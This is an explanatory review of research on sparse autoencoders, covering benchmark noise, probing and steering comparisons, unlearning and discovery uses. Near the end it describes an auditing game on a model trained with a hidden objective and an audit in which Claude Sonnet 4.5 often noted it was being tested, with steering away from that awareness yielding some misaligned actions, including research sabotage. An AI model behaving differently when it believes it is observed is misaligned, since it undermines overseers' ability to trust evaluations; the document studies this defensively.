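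Training did improve the dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, across layers, models and designs. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. Still, the experiments show that a good score does not establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, since one with largely random directions can score similarly. This doesn't mean trained latents are meaningless, because a test that cannot separate two dictionaries gives no information about which is right. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how the field evaluates autoencoders, not rejecting the method.

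### Noise in the benchmarks

Many of these tests belong to SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them. He first scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the test itself. For sparse probing with one latent, he calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the fixed decoder is smaller, at about 0.03, and Korznikov and colleagues also found it insignificant over three seeds.

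Two tests had more serious problems. One, spurious correlation removal, uses a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender in place of profession. The researcher deletes the latents most associated with the cue and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, deletes latents linked to one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. When Chanin deleted 500 latents at a time, scores on both tests fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. He recommends against using either test.

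He also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, with three random seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four variants, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. This is a problem for the many papers that support a small design change with a small gain on these tests. The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even that separated variants of one design poorly.

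Automated interpretability scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the language model that writes descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

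The instability affects individual latents much more than averages. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But for three of the four scoring methods, the ten best latents on one random draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but they compared averages, which are less affected. The problem is more serious for researchers who use the scores to choose individual latents to study. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure the right thing.

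### Whether readable latents steer better

Even a sound readability score might be a poor guide to usefulness. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each autoencoder an average interpretability score and an average steering score. A language model gave each steered output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. An output's steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

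They then compared every pair of autoencoders and counted how often the more readable one also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient, which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on half. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token, and was not statistically significant among those with 160 or more.

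Many latents have little effect on a model's output, which could have obscured a stronger relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This more than doubled the average steering score, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, for example. But the coefficient dropped to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. A weak link remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.22. The analysis compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't test whether the more readable latents within a single dictionary steer better.

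## Why did simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on practical tasks?

Simpler methods won largely because researchers could fit them directly to each task. A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, while a probe on latents has to combine directions the autoencoder learned beforehand, using only the information its encoder kept. Researchers expected readable latents to make up for this when data were scarce, noisy or unfamiliar, but latents gave no consistent benefit in the broadest tests. These results are good evidence that the autoencoders of the time were poor tools for several practical tasks, but weaker evidence about whether latents match a model's own features, because a property people care about may not be one of those features.

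### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of probes, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They took activations from the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and used autoencoders from Gemma Scope. They also replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

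To build a latent probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five baselines that used the full activation:

- logistic regression, the usual linear probe
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
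- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings for each baseline and scored every probe by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues used what they called a "quiver of arrows" test to measure what an autoencoder would add for someone who has to pick a probe before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest AUC on validation examples and recorded its AUC on separate test examples. They then repeated the choice with latent probes among the candidates. The difference between the two test AUCs is the gain from having an autoencoder.

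With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the validation examples favoured a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected little from latents under such easy conditions, so it also tested four harder ones:

| Condition | What the team varied | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best available probe, with and without latent probes |
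| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | Best available probe, with and without latent probes |
| Label noise | From 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression and a probe on 128 latents |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text | Logistic regression and one latent probe |

In the last two conditions, the validation examples were a poor guide to which probe to choose because they no longer resembled the test examples, so these conditions needed a direct comparison.

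Latent probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, even though validation scores favoured them on as many as 40 datasets in some of these settings. Logistic regression usually outperformed them under distribution shift, where the team had hoped that readable latents would generalize better.

### An earlier advantage that disappeared

Two of the same researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, had first reached a more favourable conclusion. In a post, they reported that across over 60 datasets, latent probes beat the baselines in 27% of cases, and in 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, latent probes won on more than 40% of datasets. They concluded that latent probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, but later added a note saying that their results had become "substantially more negative".

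Part of the change came from asking a more practical question. A probe that wins on a quarter of tasks is useful only to someone who can tell which tasks those are. Suppose a latent probe is better by 0.02 on three tasks in ten and worse by 0.02 on the other seven, and that validation scores pick the better probe with probability *r*. Compared with always using the baseline, the average gain is

$$0.02\,\big(0.3\,r - 0.7\,(1 - r)\big) = 0.02\,(r - 0.7)$$

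Adding the latent probe as an option therefore lowers the average score unless selection using the validation examples is correct more than 70% of the time. This is hard to achieve with little data, which is where latents had seemed most promising.

Stronger baselines also removed some of the sparse autoencoders' advantage. The researchers had been most excited about using latents to find faults in datasets, but logistic regression revealed the same faults. The reversal under label noise is harder to explain, because both versions of the work compared latents with logistic regression. The later version used more datasets, a much smaller dictionary and a different method of preventing overfitting, and any of these could have contributed.

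### Anthropic's more favourable result

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for latents in October 2024. In *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect misuse related to biology. According to Smith and colleagues, the latent classifiers did best when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. This step, max-pooling, helps a classifier detect evidence that appears well before the last token.

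For a fair comparison, the baseline also has to use information from the whole prompt. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the Anthropic team max-pooled each entry of the activation vector in the same way. But a single entry seldom has a meaning of its own, and taking the maximum of each entry separately can create a pattern that no token contained. Suppose a probe detects a property by measuring activations along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and a prompt has two tokens with activations (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Both have a dot product of 0 with the direction, so neither token has the property. The pooled vector is (2, 2), whose dot product with the direction is about 2.8, so the probe would wrongly detect the property.

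Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. Training sets the direction *w*, which detects the property, and the direction *q*, which determines how much weight each token gets.

Without pooling, latent probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the team max-pooled latents on 60 of the datasets but gave the baselines only the last token, the latent probes did better 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines also used the whole prompt, through the formula above. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from giving the latent probes more of the text.

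The Anthropic result may still be right for the single dataset it came from, which could be one of the few where latents do better. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they did not have the data. Which tokens hold the evidence may also matter. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling helped only slightly in detecting harmful requests, and they suspected that the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token marking the end of the user's message.

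Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that latent classifiers beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but this result calls for similar caution. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the baselines used only the last token. The studies also differed in other ways, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not think pooling alone can explain why the results disagree.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose one task with clear practical value, detecting whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They took harmful prompts from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. They modified some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only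 how many words the text contained.

The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. Another 3,850 examples tested whether the probes worked on unfamiliar data. These came from different collections and used jailbreaks and harmless alterations that had not appeared in training.

A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A score of 0.999 means the probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in about 999 of every 1,000 pairs. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training data. But on unfamiliar prompts, these probes' scores fell more than the linear probe's, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

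The team wondered whether the problem was its autoencoders' training data. The Gemma Scope autoencoders for the chat version of the model had been trained on general text formatted as user messages, but not on the model's replies in a conversation. Fine-tuning them on real chat data improved the latent probes, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues had used latents to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and removing them probably helped the linear probe too. But the linear probe scored nearly perfectly on a varied test set, so other methods had little room to improve on it. Smith and colleagues also cite work from Apollo Research in which linear probes beat latent probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

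### Steering towards a concept

Steering could have been a better use for latents, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent had changed Claude's behaviour dramatically. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts per layer on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They sampled the concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that needed labels, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

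The benchmark tested concept detection and steering. In detection, a method had to distinguish text that expressed a given concept from text that didn't, including near misses that used a related word in a different sense. In steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each answer on its use of the concept, its response to the instruction and its fluency, as in the later study by Wang and colleagues.

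Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder latents did worse than a simple difference in average activations at both steering and detection. Directions in activation space can still be useful for steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept by training it to detect and steer at the same time, and it was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning.

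The result partly depended on which latents researchers used. Wu and colleagues relied on existing automatic descriptions, which can be correct about when a latent fires but wrong about what happens when someone turns it up. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with labels from people. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which each latent fired.

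They then looked for latents that fired on most posts with a given tag and on few others. They dropped rare tags, removed latents that scored low on a measure of influence over the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair. With this selection, latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to a model's weights, but not as well as prompting.

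This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated the best latents. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches, so their result doesn't show that most latents steer well, or that a researcher will find a latent for a particular concept. Their method also needs labelled data, and not needing labels is one of the main attractions of an autoencoder. They suggest that prompting is a slightly unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. But prompting is still the obvious alternative for someone who wants the model to write about baseball.

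### Steering between languages

Prompting does not always win. Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, asked Llama 3.1 8B the same 70 questions in 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a chosen language. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of two measures, which were how often the answer was in the right language and how relevant it was. These are the average scores out of 100:

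| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in average activations | 84.5 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Prompt with the instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt with the instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in average latent values | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 15.1 |

The latents ranked third from last, not far behind the linear probe. A direction that is good for classification can therefore be poor for steering. The best method needed almost no fitting because it only subtracts one average from another.

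Gurgurov and colleagues could test autoencoders at only five layers, because nobody had published others for this model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that raw activations worked best at layer 20 and latents at layer 25, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the autoencoder. But the difference in layers probably doesn't explain the result. The layer 20 autoencoder did no better than the layer 25 one, so comparing both methods at layer 20 would leave a gap at least as large.

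Steering strength is a bigger uncertainty. Gurgurov and colleagues report that latents worked best at a strength of 15, the highest they tried, so a higher strength might have worked better. Lamsiyah and colleagues instead list a strength of 5 for both methods.

Gurgurov and colleagues also used latents in an unusual way. They shifted all latents by the average difference between two languages, so they did not test whether one readable latent can control language. They cite Chou and colleagues (2025), who changed a single latent and got the model to respond in the target language up to 90% of the time.

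### Removing knowledge

Latents also did worse at unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model after training. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons by holding the related latents at fixed values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than the baselines.

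Unlearning is a demanding test because a method has to find every place where the model stores the information. Editing latents leaves behind any knowledge in the reconstruction error or in latents that researchers didn't know to edit. The model can still answer a question if the knowledge remains in either place.

Latents have done better when the target was simple. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and beat the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues thought this case was rather niche, because autoencoders probably capture concepts like regular expressions easily. They also saw some promise in work on removing concepts from image generators.

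### Lost information

Smith and colleagues tested how much the encoder's loss of information mattered by training linear probes on reconstructions. Such a probe can draw on every latent at once, because its output is a weighted sum of all of them:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Any drop in its score therefore comes from what the autoencoder failed to copy, and not from a limit on the number of latents.

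For the original Gemma Scope autoencoder, the drop was only 0.0018 on in-distribution test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning reduced the second figure to 0.039. A drop of 0.048 would lower the linear probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.951, so it would wrongly rank about 49 in every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts instead of one. The autoencoder had kept the information needed to classify familiar prompts but lost some of what distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in new settings.

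Lost information is therefore part of the explanation, but not all of it. Fine-tuning reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts by only about a fifth, yet it closed about half of the gap for latent probes. This suggests that fine-tuning helped mainly by organizing the information into more useful latents.

Lost information may also have hurt steering between languages. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error *e*, so the average difference between two languages has two parts:

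$$\Delta x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta z + \Delta e$$

Gurgurov and colleagues added each activation's error back after steering to avoid damaging the activation. But they steered with the direction *W*decΔ*z*, which leaves out the difference in error, Δ*e*. If an autoencoder reconstructs some languages badly, Δ*e* could contain much of what distinguishes them. The autoencoder's scores were indeed uneven, at 85.4 for Chinese but only 11.3 for Vietnamese, compared with 97.6 and 96.9 for raw activations. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's training data may not have covered all the languages well.

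### Missing and distorted latents

An autoencoder can keep the information and still lack a latent that represents it well. In one distribution-shift test, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French translations. One latent scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. It was closer to a latent for the English words than to one for living rooms.

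Smith and colleagues tried several ways of giving the autoencoders more suitable training data, which should have helped a great deal if a lack of such data were the main problem. They trained new autoencoders entirely on chat data, reset some latents during fine-tuning to make room for new concepts, and added the prompts used to train the probes. None of these was measurably better than ordinary fine-tuning on chat data, though the team thought its measurements might be too noisy to detect small differences.

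Better designs did not help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Distorted latents probably contributed to the failures, but the improvements available at the time did not close the gap with simpler methods.

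### Concepts that need many latents

A sparse probe can do poorly even with accurate latents if the target depends on many of them. Suppose a label depends on the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance. The sum of any *k* of them has a correlation of √(*k*/100) with the total, which is 0.1 for one feature and 0.4 for 16. A linear probe on the full activation can use all 100 features, so it can outperform the sparse probe even if the dictionary is perfect.

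Harmful intent may be a concept of this kind. It covers many topics and depends partly on the labelers' judgment. Smith and colleagues had assumed it was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and listed the failure of that assumption as one possible explanation. But they found it surprising that a linear probe would generalize so well if the concept were merely vague.

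Kantamneni and Engels found some support for this explanation in their earlier post. Latent probes tended to do better, relative to the baselines, on tasks that a single latent could already perform. That would also explain the success with regular expressions. However, the same pattern would appear if the model had a single feature for a harder task but the autoencoder had failed to learn it, so these results cannot establish whether the concept is complex or the autoencoder is missing a latent for it.

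### The advantage of labels

In a sense, labels give linear probes an unfair advantage, because an autoencoder learns its directions without them. Latents brought no average gain even in the tests with the fewest examples, where having fewer weights to fit might be expected to help most. A latent probe fits only 16 or 128 weights, compared with about 3,500 for a probe on the full activation, but this did not make up for its less suitable directions.

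Labels made a clearer difference in steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that many dictionaries contained usable latents that automatic descriptions had not identified. Labelled posts helped to find these latents without any change to the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders therefore did poorly in AxBench partly because the wrong latents were chosen.

Sparse autoencoders should have their greatest advantage when nobody can collect suitable labels. Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts a person's profession but relies on gender. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed this reliance by deleting latents related to gender, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

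### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Marks objected that sparse probing does not test the main claims about autoencoders. Even if a dictionary broke activations down perfectly into readable latents, he would not necessarily expect a sparse probe to generalize much better than a linear one. In his view, the experiments instead tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on only a few sensible concepts. If it does not, the result counts against interpretability in general rather than against sparse autoencoders specifically.

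He thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. For three of the tasks with distribution shift, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes and asked the language model to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

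A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes can detect it and latents cannot. He would have been satisfied if latents had come close. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the autoencoders were bad. He also said that the probing result was only one of several reasons he had lost confidence, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

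The reply is convincing about usefulness but does not fully answer Marks. If harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts, an autoencoder that leaves it out is working correctly. Smith and colleagues conceded much of this in their post, writing that they had become less sure that even an optimal autoencoder should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise thought knowing a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

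Another commenter in the same thread as Marks described how this could happen. A model might have its own concept that closely resembles harmful intent but differs from it in some cases. A latent that captured the model's concept exactly would make mistakes on human labels, while a linear probe could learn the human concept. But someone trying to predict the model's behaviour would want to know the model's concept, so the commenter suggested testing how well latents predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

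## What have sparse autoencoders remained useful for?

Sparse autoencoders remained most useful for discovery, when a researcher has no particular concept in mind and wants ideas about what is going on. Researchers have used them to find faults in training data, to learn which headlines attract clicks, and to study how a model changed during training. In some of these cases, a simpler method worked about as well.

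### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the mixed record follows a pattern. Sparse autoencoders lost to other methods on tasks where the researcher starts with a concept, such as "basketball player", and needs to detect it or make a model write about it. They did well on tasks where the researcher is trying to discover the concepts, such as finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

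A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary provides a list of candidate concepts that is varied enough to be interesting and short enough to search. There are far fewer ways to produce such a list than to act on a concept someone has already named, which probes and prompts can do. Peng and colleagues also argue that a bad latent does less damage in discovery, because researchers can test a hypothesis without it. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprise predicts clicks, they can have a language model mark every headline that expresses surprise, including those the latent missed, and check whether the marked headlines get more clicks.

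This is a good argument about false leads, but it doesn't cover missed ones. Suppose a latent fires on a share *s* of the documents that contain a concept, and on no others. If the concept appears in a share *p*₁ of one collection and *p*₂ of another, the latent's frequencies differ by

$$s\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

With *s* at 0.5, a real difference of 10 percentage points looks like 5. The latent drops down the ranking, and the researcher may never test it. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept, no later check will recover the concept.

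### Hypotheses about labelled text

The clearest positive result that Peng and colleagues cite comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Movva is also a lead author of Peng and colleagues' position paper, so it is not an independent assessment of the method.

The method starts with texts that each have a label or number attached, such as headlines with click counts. It has three steps:

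1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. Select the latents that best predict the label. One option is LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate each selected latent and texts that don't activate it, and ask it to describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". On synthetic data with known answers, Movva and colleagues recovered those answers with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the baselines. On real data, they got about twice as many statistically significant findings, with 10 to 100 times less compute than recent methods based on language models. They tested the method on the online headlines and on partisan differences in speeches to the US Congress.

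According to Peng and colleagues, the baselines included prompting a language model, topic models, and counts of short word sequences. Another baseline, which selected dimensions of the embeddings directly instead of using the autoencoder, also did worse. This comparison is the most informative because it isolates what the autoencoder adds.

A hypothesis of this kind describes a correlation. If sports headlines get more clicks and often contain numbers, "contains numbers" may predict clicks even if the numbers don't attract readers. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by changing the second step. The researcher lists other variables, such as topic, and selects latents that still predict the label after accounting for them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes that social scientists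 both search for hypotheses and formally test them.

Biologists have tried a similar approach. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Adams and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. Adams and colleagues found latents that predict properties such as thermostability (how well a protein withstands heat) and suggest how a protein's sequence determines its function. Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with a simpler method, so this study is weaker evidence than the work on headlines.

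### Faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues found a fault in their own data while preparing their test of harmful requests. One of the sparse autoencoder latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

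Kantamneni and colleagues used linear probes to reveal such faults. They ran a probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the passages that it scored highest. If those passages share only question marks, the probe has probably learned to detect question marks.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), including Smith and Nanda, made a more systematic case for using latents to study text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value each latent reached in each document. The autoencoder had 65,536 latents, most of which already had descriptions. Since the aim is to understand the documents, it doesn't matter which model or person wrote them.

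To compare two collections, the team subtracted the frequency of each latent in one from its frequency in the other. They used this method to compare xAI's Grok-4 with nine other models on the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points, which a language model confirmed by judging every response. As a baseline, the team had a language model read pairs of responses and propose differences. The latents led to larger confirmed differences on average, while the baseline required language models to process two to eight times as much text. That comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the autoencoder.

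The team also looked for properties that occur together unexpectedly. They measured this by normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\!\big(p_{ij} / (p_i\, p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of documents that activate each latent, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the share that activate both. A value of 0 means the latents are independent, and 1 means they always occur together. If each latent activates on 10 of 1,000 documents and both activate on 8, the value is about 0.91. The team ignored pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are obvious.

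Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding 10 artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. The additions contained odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, or baseball rules in slang. The latents revealed these combinations, but a language model given the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the team shuffled the texts.

They then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were correlated with latents for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data did not find this pattern. The team tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase. A problem with several parts and a named character could trigger it,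 even if the problem was about programming. This is one of the strongest cases for sparse autoencoders as a tool for discovery, because the latents led the team to a specific claim about a model and new experiments confirmed it.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which investigators tried to identify a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. Investigators had sparse autoencoders among their tools, and Smith and colleagues cited this work as a sign of sparse autoencoders' potential for investigating mysterious behaviour.

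The best simple baseline was semantic search, which finds passages by meaning. An investigator who can search the training data for suspicious topics may find the objective there, without examining the model's activations. Marks took this as evidence that training data are easier to understand than he had realized, which reduces the need for interpretability of any kind. He drew almost no conclusion from it about sparse autoencoders in particular. The baseline requires access to the training data, however, which an outside auditor may not have.

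### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. Transcoders, which descend from sparse autoencoders, are meant to describe the computation. A transcoder takes the input *x* to part of a network, often a layer of neurons, and predicts that part's output *y*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

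Training minimizes the squared distance between *y* and *ŷ* while keeping *z* sparse, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct *x*. The transcoder can therefore replace the original layer, with a few readable latents in place of many neurons. In some versions, a latent also contributes to the outputs of several later layers.

Researchers can then trace how one latent affects another. Suppose latent *i* has value *z*ᵢ and adds the direction *d*ᵢ to the activation, and latent *j*, in a later layer, reads the activation with the encoder row *r*ⱼ. Counting only the direct path between them, and holding the model's other nonlinear steps fixed, latent *i* contributes

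$$z_i\,(r_j \cdot d_i)$$

to latent *j* before its activation function. A traced circuit is a graph of the largest contributions, running from the words of a prompt to the model's next word. It describes one prompt at a time, so a different prompt may produce a different graph.

The transcoder's output is not exact, so the graph also needs a node for the error ε = *y* − *ŷ*, which contributes *r*ⱼ·ε. If two latents contribute 0.9 and 0.3 and the error contributes 0.8, then the latents leave 40% of the input to latent *j* unexplained. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a post by agarriga, explains that the latents describe a circuit well if the error node hardly matters to it, but have missed something relevant if the error node matters a great deal. According to the post, Anthropic used error nodes for the many circuits it published in 2025.

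Peng and colleagues describe two of those circuits, from work by Lindsey and colleagues. In the first, the model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for words that rhyme with "it", and for "rabbit" itself, were active as soon as the first line ended, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before it started the second line. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. In the second, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a latent for sums of roughly 40 and 50 with a latent for a final digit of 5, which together gave 95.

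Someone who already suspected that the model plans its rhymes could have trained a probe to look for "rabbit" at the end of the first line. But it is much less likely that anyone would have thought to train a probe for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50". The addition circuit is therefore the better example of an advantage over probes in discovery.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an investigation that used latents for discovery and intervention. The model behaved very well in tests for misalignment, but its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. If it behaved well because it recognized the tests, the results might not carry over to ordinary use.

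Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misalignment, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. On one set of artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, the activity of a latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" had increased most. For that set, the team measured the latents only on the prompts, so the model's own comments about being tested cannot explain the increase.

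Anthropic had already seen the model mention tests more often as training went on, and in these scenarios the final model did so over 80% of the time. Anyone who read the responses could have formed the same hypothesis without the latents. The latents added evidence that the change was also present in the model's activations before it wrote anything, and they gave the team specific directions to test.

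The team then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were latents, including four from the comparison of the two versions. The other four were contrastive vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. For example, the team took the activation for a sentence saying that the assistant was undergoing testing and subtracted the activation for one saying that it was having a conversation. These were the results on three sets of scenarios:

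| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the team steered with ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. On the artificial scenarios, the random latents reduced mentions of testing by less and never produced a misaligned action, so the effect is unlikely to come from disturbing the model alone. Even with steering, the final model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial scenarios.

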